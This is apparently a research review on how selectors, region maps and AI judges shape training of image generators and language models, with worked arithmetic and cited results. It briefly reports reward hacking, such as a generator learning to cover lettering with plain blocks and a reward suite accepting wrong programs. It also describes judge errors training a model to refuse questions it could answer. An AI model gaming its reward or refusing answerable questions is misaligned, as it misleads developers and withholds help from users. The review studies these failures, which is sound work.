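The preservation constraint applies equally to sound regions and to flawed ones that the selector didn't mark. Suppose a picture contains malformed hands, repairing any one changes the pixels by 20 on the constraint's scale, and β is 0.001, the value used for artifacts.

| Malformed hand | Reward gained by repair | Penalty for repair | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
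| Marked | 0.010 | 0 | +0.010 |
| Unmarked, but lowers the score | 0.010 | 0.020 | −0.010 |
| Unmarked, with no effect on the score | 0 | 0.020 | −0.020 |

In the second row, the reward favours a repair but the constraint blocks it. The case in the third row may well be common for artifacts, because one model supplies both the score and the map and could miss the same malformed hand in both. A separate reward model wouldn't necessarily help, since *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that existing rewards systematically overlook structural flaws.

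This is worse than masking a token, because the model may still learn to predict a masked token by training on similar tokens elsewhere. Likewise, a generator that learns to draw the marked hands properly would probably draw the unmarked ones better too, but here the constraint works against that improvement. If the selector regularly misses one type of flaw, the constraint has this effect on every training picture that contains it.

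The square root often makes the push weaker than the table suggests, though. If other unmarked regions have already changed by 60, a further change of 20 raises the total only to about 63, which adds 0.003 to the penalty instead of 0.020. Repairing the second hand would then bring a net gain of 0.007, but repairing the third would still bring none. Changes of this size are realistic. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the similarity scores in the paper imply that a typical picture changed by about 70 in total, including the marked regions.

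Missing objects are harder to map. If the prompt asks for a dog and the image has none, it isn't clear which region to mark, and Xing and colleagues acknowledge that such regions are difficult to predict. If the map marks nothing, the constraint covers the whole image, so adding the dog anywhere incurs a penalty.

Marking a sound region does less harm. The region loses its protection, but it changes only if changing it would increase the reward or if training elsewhere affects it. Enlarging the marks therefore seems a sensible precaution.

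### Maps from the reward's gradient

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SGA-Flow-GRPO*, build their map from gradients alone, much as *Grad2Reward* does with a text judge. They measure how strongly each pixel affects the reward and multiply the picture's advantage by a weight for each region. Focus-N-Fix marks the pixels with the largest effect. Yang and colleagues found that these were often irrelevant to the prompt, so they give them the *least* weight:

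weight = σ(−(g − median of g) / (0.1 × MAD))

Here g is the size of the gradient at a pixel, σ again gives a value between 0 and 1, and MAD is the median distance of the pixels' gradients from the median gradient. A pixel with the median gradient gets a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0.00005 at one MAD above the median and 0.99995 at one MAD below it. By definition, half of the pixels lie at least one MAD from the median, so the formula produces something close to a hard mask, although Yang and colleagues wanted to avoid a hard mask's abrupt edges. The constant 0.1 was the largest they tried and worked best, so a larger one, which would make the map softer, might work better still.

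The map also splits every picture in half, whatever its quality, because half of the pixels always have below-median gradients. It doesn't locate flaws, and only the advantage determines whether a region becomes more or less likely. Yang and colleagues explain that regions which don't match the prompt tend to have large gradients. Giving these regions little weight makes sense when a picture scores above average, because the update then reinforces the parts that do match. But when a picture scores below average, the update mostly penalizes the matching parts and largely spares the region that caused the low score.

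On GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right number, colours and positions, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.63 before training and 0.95 after 1,800 steps. Ordinary Flow-GRPO reached 0.92 after 4,800 steps. Much of the speedup came from another change, computing the update separately for each small patch of the picture. Adding the map hardly changed the speed but raised the final score further. The comparisons don't include a shuffled map, so it isn't clear how much the placement of the weights matters.

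GenEval's checks aren't differentiable, so the map came from PickScore and ImageReward, two models that predict human preferences. In the run that scored 0.95, neither contributed to the reward. The map and the reward therefore had different blind spots. A region that failed GenEval's checks could get almost no weight, and so little training, because of how the other two models responded to it. The method protects unmarked regions only through a mild penalty on drift that applies everywhere.

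Gradients aren't the only source for such a map. *STAR* (2026), for instance, uses attention to the key parts of the prompt.

### Defects located word by word

Lettering is easier to judge by region because the prompt often specifies what each piece of text should be. In *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a selector, TextDART, to find every piece of text in a picture, transcribe it and mark malformed letters. Half of each text's reward depends on whether the wording is right and half on whether the letters are well formed.

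They then compare each text only with the same text in other pictures made from the same prompt. If one poster has a good title and a bad subtitle, and another has the reverse, training reinforces the good title in the first and the good subtitle in the second. A text's total credit doesn't depend on its size, so a large headline doesn't outweigh small print.

Hu and colleagues object that earlier region-based methods, such as *SpatialFlow-GRPO* (2026) for image editing, rely on a match between region and target that is unreliable in the early, noisy steps. At that stage the generator hasn't settled where the subtitle will go, so a map drawn on the finished picture may assign the subtitle's credit to whatever occupied that spot earlier. Their solution is to begin with the whole picture's advantage and shift to the regional ones as the noise falls:

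share of whole-picture advantage = (noise at this step − lowest noise) / (highest noise − lowest noise)

These are results for English text with the Qwen-Image generator:

| Advantage used | Word accuracy, CVTG-2k test | Edit distance, OneIG test (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture only | 84.6% | 18.82 |
| Regions only | 85.7% | 17.26 |
| Shift from whole picture to regions | 87.8% | 13.44 |

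The shift also beat a fixed mixture and a linear schedule. This supports the objection, although Hu and colleagues didn't measure how often regions and targets were mismatched at each step. The objection applies to Yang and colleagues' method, which uses one map from the finished picture at every step. It matters much less for Focus-N-Fix, which sends gradients back through only the last two steps.

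On FLUX.1-dev, a weaker generator, word accuracy on CVTG-2k rose from 50.3% to 83.4%. Flow-GRPO reached 68.6% with a reward from ordinary text-recognition software and 77.2% with TextPecker, an earlier model that penalises malformed letters but scores the picture as a whole.

Text-recognition software often reads a malformed letter as the normal one, so a reward based on it can miss the error. In Hu and colleagues' test, the software flagged none of the malformed text. When ten people chose the most accurate text from four versions of Qwen-Image, they picked the version trained on this reward less often than the untrained one (9.4% against 21.3% of the time). They picked the version trained with the new method 46.8% of the time. Applying the same software's scores to individual regions improved most measures, but the reward still missed malformed letters because, as Hu and colleagues write,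 regional credit "can only amplify what the reward perceives".

TextDART has gaps as well. It missed about 21% of the malformed text in English and 23% in Chinese, and the effect of a miss depends on the type of error:

- *It reads a malformed letter as normal.* The letter earns full marks for its shape, so training can reinforce it.
- *It overlooks text that the prompt didn't request.* The region counts as background, where the penalty for drifting from the original generator is twice as strong as on text. As in Focus-N-Fix, the flaw is then protected.
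- *It overlooks text that the prompt did request.* The text counts as missing and gets a reward of zero, even if it is perfect. The method penalises the area where the text appeared in other pictures from the same prompt.

Hu and colleagues penalized the background more strongly because, when they weighted text and background equally, the generator learned to cover text with plain blocks, which contain no malformed letters.

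### Do the maps miss some flaws more than others?

None of these papers tests whether a type of flaw that the map misses becomes a gap in the trained generator. Xing and colleagues compare how well their generators follow different categories of prompt, such as perspective or position, but they give no figures for the map in those categories. They also publish four failures without explaining them. Hu and colleagues report TextDART's misses by language, but the difference between English and Chinese is too small to learn much from.

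*Where, What, Why, and Importance* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a test. It compares ImageDoctor, a model that produces maps of flaws, with the paper's own detector, which draws a box around each flaw. The table shows the share of flawed pictures in which each found at least one flaw of the right type. Only ImageDoctor had trained on pictures from the same dataset.

| Selector | Artifacts | Mismatches with the prompt |
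|---|---|---|
| ImageDoctor, low cut | 93.9% | 14.3% |
| ImageDoctor, high cut | 76.2% | 0.4% |
| Box detector | 69.8% | 50.0% |

ImageDoctor is very poor at detecting mismatches, which an average over artifacts and mismatches would hide. It also tends to mark normal faces and hands as flawed. Focus-N-Fix used a different model for its artifact and mismatch maps, but that model came from the project that produced this dataset, so its mismatch maps could have a similar weakness.

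Annotators often disagree about where artifacts and mismatches are. When a second group of people annotated Zhang and colleagues' test pictures, their boxes agreed poorly with the first group's, with F1 scores of 0.28 for artifacts and 0.41 for mismatches. (Two boxes matched if their overlap was at least half of their combined area.) The detector scored 0.26 and 0.39, nearly as well as the second group, so some of its apparent misses may be matters of opinion.

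Zhang and colleagues also trained generators with both selectors. Their method starts with one reward for the whole picture, subtracts a penalty inside each box, and compares each location across eight pictures from the same prompt. A missed flaw therefore scores higher than a detected flaw at the same spot in another picture, and training may reinforce the missed flaw.

If ImageDoctor's blind spot carried over, the generator trained with its maps should match prompts less well, but the results were mixed. On FLUX.1-dev, a standard measure of how well pictures match their prompts rose from 0.912 to 0.945 with ImageDoctor and to 0.915 with the boxes. On Qwen-Image, it fell from 0.969 to 0.941 with ImageDoctor and to 0.965 with the boxes. Neither result isolates the map's effect, because the two methods used different whole-picture rewards, either of which could detect mismatches that the map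 missed. A cleaner test would keep the reward the same and compare two runs, one with a type of flaw, such as malformed hands, removed from an otherwise good map, and one with an equal number of marks removed at random.

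## Which selection errors average out and which persist

Two selectors that make the same number of errors can do very different amounts of damage. A short calculation shows why, whether they select tokens, sentences or whole documents.

### The effect of a wrong weight

Let g be the gradient of the loss on one item, w the selector's weight for that item, and w* the right weight. Training follows the average of w × g when it should follow the average of w* × g, so the update is off by

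E[(w − w*) × g]

where E stands for the average over all the data. Splitting the data into kinds gives a sum with one term per kind:

share of the kind × (average weight error × average gradient + covariance of weight error and gradient)

Everything in the brackets refers to items of that kind. The covariance is zero if the selector's errors within the kind are unrelated to what the items teach, but not if, for example, the selector keeps the easy sentences about pharmacology and drops the hard ones.

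Suppose every item is good, so w* is always 1, and the selector drops 10% of items regardless of their kind or gradient. The average weight error is then −0.1 for every kind, and the covariances are zero. The update keeps its direction but becomes a tenth shorter, though Adam or the normaliser largely restores its length. It also becomes about 5% noisier, because it averages over fewer items.

Random errors mostly cancel out over many updates, but systematic errors add up. Suppose each update has a random error of size 1 and a systematic error of size 0.1 that always points the same way. After 100 updates, each type totals about 10. After 10,000 updates, the random errors total about 100 and the systematic errors 1,000. In a real run, later gradients would correct some of this, but only if the data still contain examples that counteract the error.

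When some of the data are bad, random selection errors let a few bad items through, which is why noisy labels weakened Rathi and Radford's medical filter.

### A thousand sentences

Suppose 20 of 1,000 good sentences are of a rare kind, and a selector keeps 90% of the common sentences and 10% of the rare ones. The table compares this selector with a random mask that keeps the same total number of sentences.

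| | Common kept | Rare kept | Total kept | Rare share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 980 | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| Selector | 882 | 2 | 884 | 0.23% |
| Random mask | 866.3 | 17.7 | 884 | 2.0% |

Both masks keep 88.4% of the sentences and make 116 false rejections, so a developer who measured only accuracy would rate them equal. But the selector cuts the rare kind's share by almost nine-tenths, while the random mask leaves it unchanged on average. If each of the 20 rare sentences independently has a 10% chance of surviving the selector, there is a 12% chance that none survive.

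The number of rare sentences kept matters as well as their share. With a million sentences in the same proportions, the selector would keep 2,000 rare ones. That may be enough for learning a grammatical pattern, but not for learning 20,000 separate facts that each appear in one sentence.

### Learning from other kinds

Even if the weight on one kind of data falls to zero, the model's performance on that kind can still change, because the model uses shared parameters for different kinds of data. For example, training on French news will probably improve the French recipes a model writes.

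How much a small update helps the rare kind depends on how well the gradients of the two kinds align. Alignment is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. In the thousand-sentence example, if both average gradients have length 1 and Z counts all 1,000 sentences, the loss on the rare kind falls in proportion to these numbers:

| Alignment of the two kinds | No mask | Random mask | Selector | Rare kind fully masked |
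|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.314 | 0.278 | 0.267 | 0.265 |
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0 |
| −0.01 | 0.010 | 0.009 | −0.007 | −0.009 |

(The last column assumes that the selector still keeps 90% of the common sentences.)

At an alignment of 0.3, the model learns almost everything about the rare kind from the common one, so the selector's blind spot hardly matters. At zero, the model learns the rare kind ten times more slowly than it would without a mask. In the last row, training on the common sentences slightly damages the model's performance on the rare kind. The rare sentences normally outweigh this damage, but selection leaves too few of them, and the model gets worse at the rare kind.

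False rejections therefore do the most harm to isolated facts and to behaviour that the rest of the data trains against. Alignment also changes during a run. A rare kind of example may improve early on because it shares grammar and vocabulary with the rest of the data, then stop improving when only its own facts remain to be learned.

### When the selector sets a reward

Suppose that on one kind of question, a judge accepts a fraction a of the wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of the right ones, and that these errors are otherwise random. Under Dr. GRPO, the version of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, the expected update on that kind of question is 1 − a − b times the update that correct rewards would give. The judge's rewards therefore train the model in the wrong direction, on average, only when a + b is greater than 1.

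If a judge accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, the update keeps its direction and 80% of its size. If the judge accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 60% of right ones, the update keeps 35% of its size. But if it accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects 80% of right ones, the update shrinks to 20% of its size and reverses direction, so the model learns to prefer wrong answers. A judge could be this bad on a rare kind of question and still have a very low overall error rate.

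### Giving every item a chance

Survey statisticians solved a similar problem long ago. A survey may deliberately include some people more often than others, and a plain average of the answers would then be biased. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, presented a general method for samples with unequal selection probabilities. The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* gives their estimate of a population total as

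sum over the sampled items of y / π

where y is an item's value and π is the probability of including it. An item with a 10% chance of inclusion counts ten times when it appears and not at all otherwise, so on average it counts once.

*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) applies this *inverse-probability weighting* to machine learning where labels are expensive. For each item, the algorithm chooses a probability p and requests the label with that probability. Each labeled item enters the training set with weight 1/p. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) notes that the resulting estimate of a model's error is unbiased under any rule for choosing p that keeps it above zero for every item.

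In the thousand-sentence example, each surviving common sentence would get a weight of 1.11 and each surviving rare one a weight of 10. The 882 common sentences then count as 980 and the two rare ones as 20, which restores the rare sentences' share to 2.0%.

The price is variance. This table shows the typical error in the rare kind's total weight for a single set of 20 rare sentences.

| Chance of keeping each sentence | Weight if kept | Typical error in the total | Chance that none survives |
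|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.11 | 7% | Almost zero |
| 50% | 2 | 22% | Almost zero |
| 10% | 10 | 67% | 12% |
| 5% | 20 | 97% | 36% |
| 0% | Undefined | – | 100% |

At a 5% chance of selection, the rare kind is absent from more than a third of such sets. In another 38%, only one rare sentence is selected, with a weight of 20, and in the rest the rare kind counts for at least twice what it should. These errors average out over a long run, and with 20,000 rare sentences the typical error is only 3%. But a single sentence with a weight of 20 can still disturb an update, and if the training software limits the size of each update, as it often does, some of the bias returns.

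If selection keeps 0% of rare sentences, no weighting of the remaining data can recover their content, because two collections of text that differ only in what their rare sentences say would be identical after selection.

Most selector models don't choose at random. If a selector keeps the top 60% of tokens by score, each token's probability of being kept is effectively 1 or 0. The few rare items that pass may also be unusual for their kind, so multiplying their weight by ten would not make them representative. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that reweighting works because the algorithm chooses at random with a probability it knows. A developer would have to add random selection, for instance by keeping everything above the cut and a random 5% of everything below it.

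Full correction also undoes the selection. If every rejected item has a 5% chance of being kept and a weight of 20 if it is, on average the model trains on all the noise and falsehoods the selector was meant to remove. It would make more sense to have a person or a stronger model check the random 5% and to give the weight of 20 only to items that pass, though the correction would then be only as good as the check. This is close to the correction's original use in active learning, with an expensive check in place of an expensive label.

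### Do weights still matter after long training?

Weights may matter less than this arithmetic suggests. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 images of each, and weighted the loss on the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often the network answered "dog". After 1,000 passes over the data, the effect had largely vanished in an ordinary network. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of the test images, while networks that differed only in their random starting values agreed on 78%.

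The same thing happened when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. But the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to lose their effect, and developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, preserved some of the weights' effect.

By contrast, when Byrd and Lipton removed many of the images of one class, the network clearly favoured the other class, and adjusting the loss weights to compensate did not restore the balance. This is a problem for inverse-probability weighting in long runs, because a large weight on the few remaining examples may lose its effect and so fail to make up for the missing ones.

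*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains the fading mathematically. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it no longer has to get one example wrong to get another right. It can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident, and the examples closest to the boundary between the classes come to dominate the gradient, whatever their weights. For simple linear models, the paper proves that training approaches the boundary with the widest possible margin on both sides, and that the weights affect only how fast it does so.

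Their proof requires every weight to lie between 1/M and M for some constant M above 1, which excludes zero. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain the main result intuitively. Giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times, which doesn't move the widest-margin boundary. But a weight of zero deletes the example, which can move the boundary if that example was one of the closest to it.

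A toy model shows the difference. Suppose an example has its own parameter m, which starts at zero, and its loss is e^−m. A larger m means a more confident correct answer. Under continuous training with weight w, m equals ln(1 + w × t) after time t.

| Training time | m at weight 1 | m at weight 0.1 | m at weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 11.5 | 0 |

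The confidence of the example with weight 0.1 rises from 29% to 83% of the other example's, while the masked example's confidence does not change. In a real network, the masked example might still improve through shared parameters.

Later work has narrowed the finding. Wang and colleagues blame the standard loss, which shrinks exponentially as confidence grows. When they replaced it with one that shrinks more slowly, the weights kept their effect even in networks that fitted all their training data. On image tests, this raised accuracy by up to 9% compared with weighting the standard loss. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites experiments in which larger models responded less to loss weights than smaller ones. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) discusses short runs, where weighting remains useful.

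Most of this work concerns classifiers that can get every training example right. A language model in pretraining usually can't, because the same opening words continue differently in different documents. Xu and colleagues show that when no model can fit all the data, the weights help determine the final solution, however long training lasts. Weights should therefore keep their effect in pretraining. Their effect would be most likely to fade when a developer fine-tunes a large model for many passes on a small dataset.

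Where fading occurs, a minimum weight above zero gives a chance to recover both to good items that the selector misjudged and to bad items that it correctly down-weighted.

### A selector that nearly removed Chinese

In November 2026, Fan and Jaggi (2026), in *DAiSy*, reported a near-zero weight on half of a training corpus. They pretrained small models on web text in Chinese, French, German, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian. Chinese made up 50.1% of the tokens in the natural mix. (Their corpus totals imply about 39%, perhaps because of a different way of counting tokens, but the result doesn't depend on this.)

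One selector used a frozen model to embed each document and compared the result with the average embedding of a target set. It kept the most similar sixteenth of the tokens. When the target was a set of high-quality web pages, only 0.1% of the selected tokens were Chinese. A Chinese token had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of selection, compared with 1 in 8 for the other languages. Correcting for this with inverse-probability weights of 8,000 would be useless, even if the selector had chosen at random.

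Fan and Jaggi attribute the failure to the diversity of the data and a weak embedding model. The averaging may also have contributed, because five of the six languages are European, so an average embedding could easily lie closer to them than to Chinese.

Their own selector, DAiSy, learns during the run to predict how well a document's gradient aligns with the target's, which is the alignment discussed above. These are the results with the same selection rate:

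| Selector and target | Chinese share | Loss on natural web mix | Loss on benchmarks | Global-MMLU accuracy | INCLUDE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1% | 2.879 | 3.526 | 25.91% | 27.43% |
| Similarity, high-quality pages | 0.1% | 3.473 | 3.607 | 26.27% | 28.15% |
| DAiSy, high-quality pages | 25–30% | 3.124 | 3.244 | 26.54% | 29.91% |
| DAiSy, benchmark questions | About 80% | 3.390 | 3.500 | 26.18% | 27.57% |

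The accuracy scores do not show the problem. The model that saw almost no Chinese after selection scored slightly higher on both tests than the model trained without a selector. Both tests are multiple-choice with four options, so random guessing scores about 25%, and models this small barely exceed that.

The loss on natural web text is more informative, but part of the increase comes from moving towards high-quality pages. A model trained on all the high-quality pages, with no further selection, had a loss of 3.305 on the same text. The loss by language is the clearest evidence: with the similarity selector, only Portuguese improved steadily, and the other five languages got much worse. Excluding Chinese can explain the gap in Chinese, but not why French or German got worse. The selector may have chosen a narrow range of documents in those languages too.

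DAiSy made the opposite error with the benchmark questions. The questions were balanced across languages, but DAiSy drew about 80% of its tokens from Chinese, and the loss on web text improved only in Chinese. Benchmark losses in Chinese fell by 0.12 to 0.35 across the selection rates tested, while losses in German stayed above those of the model without a selector.

Balancing the candidates did not solve the problem for the similarity selector. In another run, each language supplied a sixth of the candidates and the target combined both sets, but the selector still took 1.1% of its tokens from Chinese and 48.0% from Portuguese. The resulting model did worse on every loss and both tests than one trained on the balanced text without selection. Keeping a fixed fraction of each language, such as the best sixteenth, would preserve the shares, though it couldn't prevent bad choices within a language.

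### Filtering the same data repeatedly

Selection errors compound when a model trains on filtered output from its predecessor. In the thousand-sentence example, each round of filtering divides the ratio of rare to common sentences by nine. If each new model reproduces the filtered proportions exactly, the rare share falls from 2.0% to 0.23%, 0.025% and 0.003% over three rounds. A mild bias can have the same effect more slowly. If a selector keeps 90% of common items and 80% of rare ones, the rare share falls to about 0.19% after 20 rounds.

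Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, simulated such loops using simple statistical distributions instead of language models. In each generation, a selector kept the samples closest to a fixed target, and the researchers fitted the next distribution to those samples. One simulation started from a mixture of common and rare components. The table shows the share of the smallest component after 200 generations.

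| Samples per generation | New samples only, no selector | New samples only, with selector | All data kept, no selector | All data kept, with selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 27.9% | 16.5% |
| 300 | 10.9% | 0% | 21.2% | 16.9% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 1.2% | 24.3% | 15.9% |

With 300 or 500 new samples per generation, the selector erased or nearly erased a component that otherwise survived. With 100, the component vanished even without a selector. A component can disappear from a small sample by chance, and later generations then have no examples to relearn it from. Random errors don't always average out in a loop, because each generation inherits the last one's errors. Keeping all earlier data, including the original sample, preserved the component, although the selector still reduced its share.

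Qiao and colleagues found similar effects with real models. When a selector for an image generator kept pictures close to the average airplane, the other nine image classes rapidly dwindled. They also repeatedly fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on its own news summaries, keeping only those that shared the most wording with reference summaries about technology. The model then did worse on other topics than one trained on randomly selected summaries, so the loss came from the choice of summaries and not just from repeated training on the model's own output.

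A biased selector can still do better than random selection. Qiao and colleagues gave selectors an unrepresentative set of real images for reference and measured FID, the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. After ten rounds on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten varied classes, choosing images close to the reference average gave an FID of 116, compared with 106 for random selection. On CelebA, a set of faces, the same method scored 87 and random selection 96. The researchers suggest that faces are so alike that even a biased reference captures their main features. A broader reference, made by combining the sets of ten separate data holders, lowered the FID to 71 on CIFAR-10 and 69 on CelebA.

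## An experiment on what a judge's errors do to new questions

A judge that is wrong about one kind of question should do more harm than one that makes the same number of errors at random. Yue and Vance tested this in 814 training runs, in which many different judges rewarded models for the same task. The judges' mistakes about single answers mostly affected only the questions they had graded, but their mistakes about a kind of question spread to questions that weren't in training.

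### The task and the graders

Two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, learned to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only if the grader was more likely than not to accept. Each run used 750 training questions from one of three public sets, TriviaQA, PopQA or NQ-open, and lasted 120 GRPO steps. At each step the model wrote eight replies to each of 32 questions, so each question came up about five times. A penalty kept the model close to the original model. The test used about 750 other questions from the same set.

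The graders fell into several groups:

- an answer key, which looks for one of a list of accepted strings in the reply
- five judges of 8 to 13 billion parameters, which see the question and the reply but no reference answer
- two better-informed judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and one of the five (Qwen3.5-9B) with the reference answer in its prompt
- the untrained model's own majority answer
- graders whose errors the researchers placed by hand

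For the ground truth, the researchers counted an answer as correct if either the answer key or a separate check by Sonnet accepted it. Human annotators agreed with Sonnet's check on 93% of the items they could decide.

A judge reports the probability that an answer is correct, and the cut is how high that probability must be for the answer to be accepted. At the ordinary cut of 0.5, the Qwen3.5 judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' PopQA answers, many of them wrong, and the models trained with it learned to answer almost everything. After training with this judge, Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new PopQA questions, compared with 11 after training with the answer key. Telling the judge to accept only answers it was certain of barely changed its verdicts, so Yue and Vance raised the cut instead. The *lenient cut*, as I will call it, is where a judge accepts as many answers as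 match the answer key, and the *strict cut* is where it accepts only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

A judge that accepts fewer answers than are right must reject some right ones, however much it knows, so its blind spot shows in which right answers it rejects. About 83% of Llama's PopQA answers were right, so a judge that accepts 35% of all the answers must reject at least 58% of the right ones (1 − 0.35/0.83). At the lenient cut, the minimum is 23%.

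### How a false rejection teaches refusal

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in six of its eight samples and says "I don't know" in the other two. These are the advantages with an accurate grader and with one that rejects the correct answer:

| Grader | Reward for the answer | Reward for "I don't know" | Advantage of the answer | Advantage of "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 0.5 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
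| Rejects the correct answer | 0 | 0.5 | −0.58 | +1.73 |

The false rejection exactly reverses the update. If only one of the eight samples is a refusal, the push towards refusing rises to +2.65. If none is a refusal, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

That last case matters because, for some of the questions Llama later refused, it had given the same answer in all 32 samples before training. The judge's rejections alone could not have started those refusals. Presumably the model first learned to refuse questions it was less sure of, and this spread until it occasionally answered "I don't know" to easy questions too. The judge's rejections would then have reinforced those refusals.

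### Verdicts about single answers

When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model often memorised it, but only for that question. On training questions, judges accepted the wrong answers of the models they had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was 3 points.

The result was even clearer with a grader whose errors were designed to have no pattern. It used a hash function to choose, in effect at random, a fixed 35% of wrong answers to accept. After a model was trained with this grader, the grader accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions and 35–36% of those to new questions, about the rate expected by chance. Most of the memorising appeared when the model saw a question for the second time or later.

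Programming tasks show something similar. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small Qwen model on 250 short Python tasks whose tests accept certain wrong programs every time. Accepting these programs inflated the reward by 8.4 points, but on new tasks the model did only 0.2 points worse than one trained with much more thorough tests.

Correct verdicts barely spread to new questions either, which is more surprising, since a grader with the answers might be expected to teach a model which of its own answers to trust. Yue and Vance compared each trained model with the untrained model under a simple rule. The rule samples 32 answers per question and refuses the questions on which the samples agree least, until the refusal rate matches the trained model's. On a scale where 100 means every answer is right and refusing everything earns 50, training with the answer key scored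 0.8 points below this rule. Training with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it and training with the judge that had the reference answer scored 1.0 above, neither clearly different from zero. By a separate estimate, these graders' knowledge corrected about one answer in a hundred on new questions.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, reached much the same conclusion about refusals. In their tests, 84.3% of the answers that a trained model withheld would have been wrong. Choosing which answers to withhold afterwards, based on how much the untrained model's samples varied in meaning, gave 84.6%. But their training improved the answers themselves by about five points. The drift penalty in Yue and Vance's runs may explain why their models improved less.

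An error's effect spreads to new questions when the error follows a pattern that the model can recognise in a question or in its own reply. The table shows how much of each error's effect on training questions also appeared on new ones.

| Grader's error | Share carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers picked by a hash | 1% |
| Rejects right answers on a random half of each question type | 4% |
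| Accepts the wrong answers that one judge accepts | 9% |
| Rejects the right answers that a strict judge rejects | 17–27% |
| Accepts wrong answers if they are long | 67% |
| Rejects most right answers on eight question types | 77–87% |

False acceptances can also affect how the model answers new questions. Rewarding long wrong answers made its answers to new questions longer in all eight runs. Yue and Vance also tested whether false rejections spread further than false acceptances because they are easier to predict, and found no clear difference.

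### Capitals of former states

Yue and Vance noticed that the judges often rejected correct answers about states that no longer exist. They wrote a test on the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in training. Before training, Llama correctly named the capitals of 187 former states and all 65 present-day ones, and Qwen those of 149 and 63.

The 750 PopQA training questions included 17 about former-state capitals, of which Llama answered 12 correctly. At the strict cut, the Qwen3.5 judge rejected 11 of those 12 correct answers. The judge had some knowledge of the subject. It gave Rome a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, but the cut was 0.98.

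The next table shows the results for the capitals that Llama knew. The last column is a matched random control, in which the answer key rejected right answers at random, often enough that the model refused about as many questions overall.

| Judge and cut | Rejected of the 12 | New PopQA questions refused | Present-day capitals refused | Former capitals refused | Former capitals refused, random control |
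|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, lenient | 2 | 10% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| OLMo, lenient | 5 | 16% | 0% | 7% | 2% |
| Mistral, lenient | 5 | 24% | 0% | 38% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5, lenient | 6 | 26% | 0% | 42% | 5% |
| OLMo, strict | 9 | 58% | 5% | 89% | 46% |
| Gemma, strict | 8 | 57% | 1% | 91% | 43% |
| Mistral, strict | 10 | 64% | 6% | 94% | 59% |
| Qwen3.5, strict | 11 | 61% | 1% | 98% | 54% |

Llama refused 2% of the former capitals with the answer key and none with Sonnet. At the strict cut, the random control accounts for about half of the loss, so much of the 98% comes from strictness rather than from which items the judge rejected. The lenient cut gives better evidence of a blind spot, because random rejections caused almost no loss there. But only two of the four judges caused a large loss at that cut, and the results for each varied widely across five runs, from 10% to 68% with the Qwen3.5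 judge.

The Qwen model showed the same pattern less strongly. At the strict cut it refused 53–82% of the former capitals, compared with an average of 19% in the control. At the lenient cut the judges removed 5–29%, but most judges had only two runs each, too few to separate them from the model's own uncertainty.

### Changing twelve verdicts

These comparisons don't show whether the 12 training answers caused the loss. To find out, Yue and Vance replaced the Mistral judge with a grader that copied its rejections at the strict cut, except on the 12 answers, where they set the verdicts by hand. Each figure is the average of two runs.

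| Rejected of the 12 | Former capitals refused, Llama | Former capitals refused, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Rejecting four answers among 750 questions was enough to make Llama lose most of the category. The 31% in the first row averages two different runs, 9% and 54%, so strict grading elsewhere can also harm results on these capitals.

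A repeat of the test used a copy of the Qwen3.5 judge's rejections at the lenient cut. With all 12 answers accepted, Llama refused 5% of the former-capital questions (0%, 1% and 13% in three runs). With all 12 rejected, it refused 90% (79%, 93% and 100%). Its refusal rate on new PopQA questions overall was only 8% with the answers accepted and 6% with them rejected, so a developer watching that rate would have seen a slight improvement. This is the study's strongest result, because the two graders differed only in those 12 verdicts.

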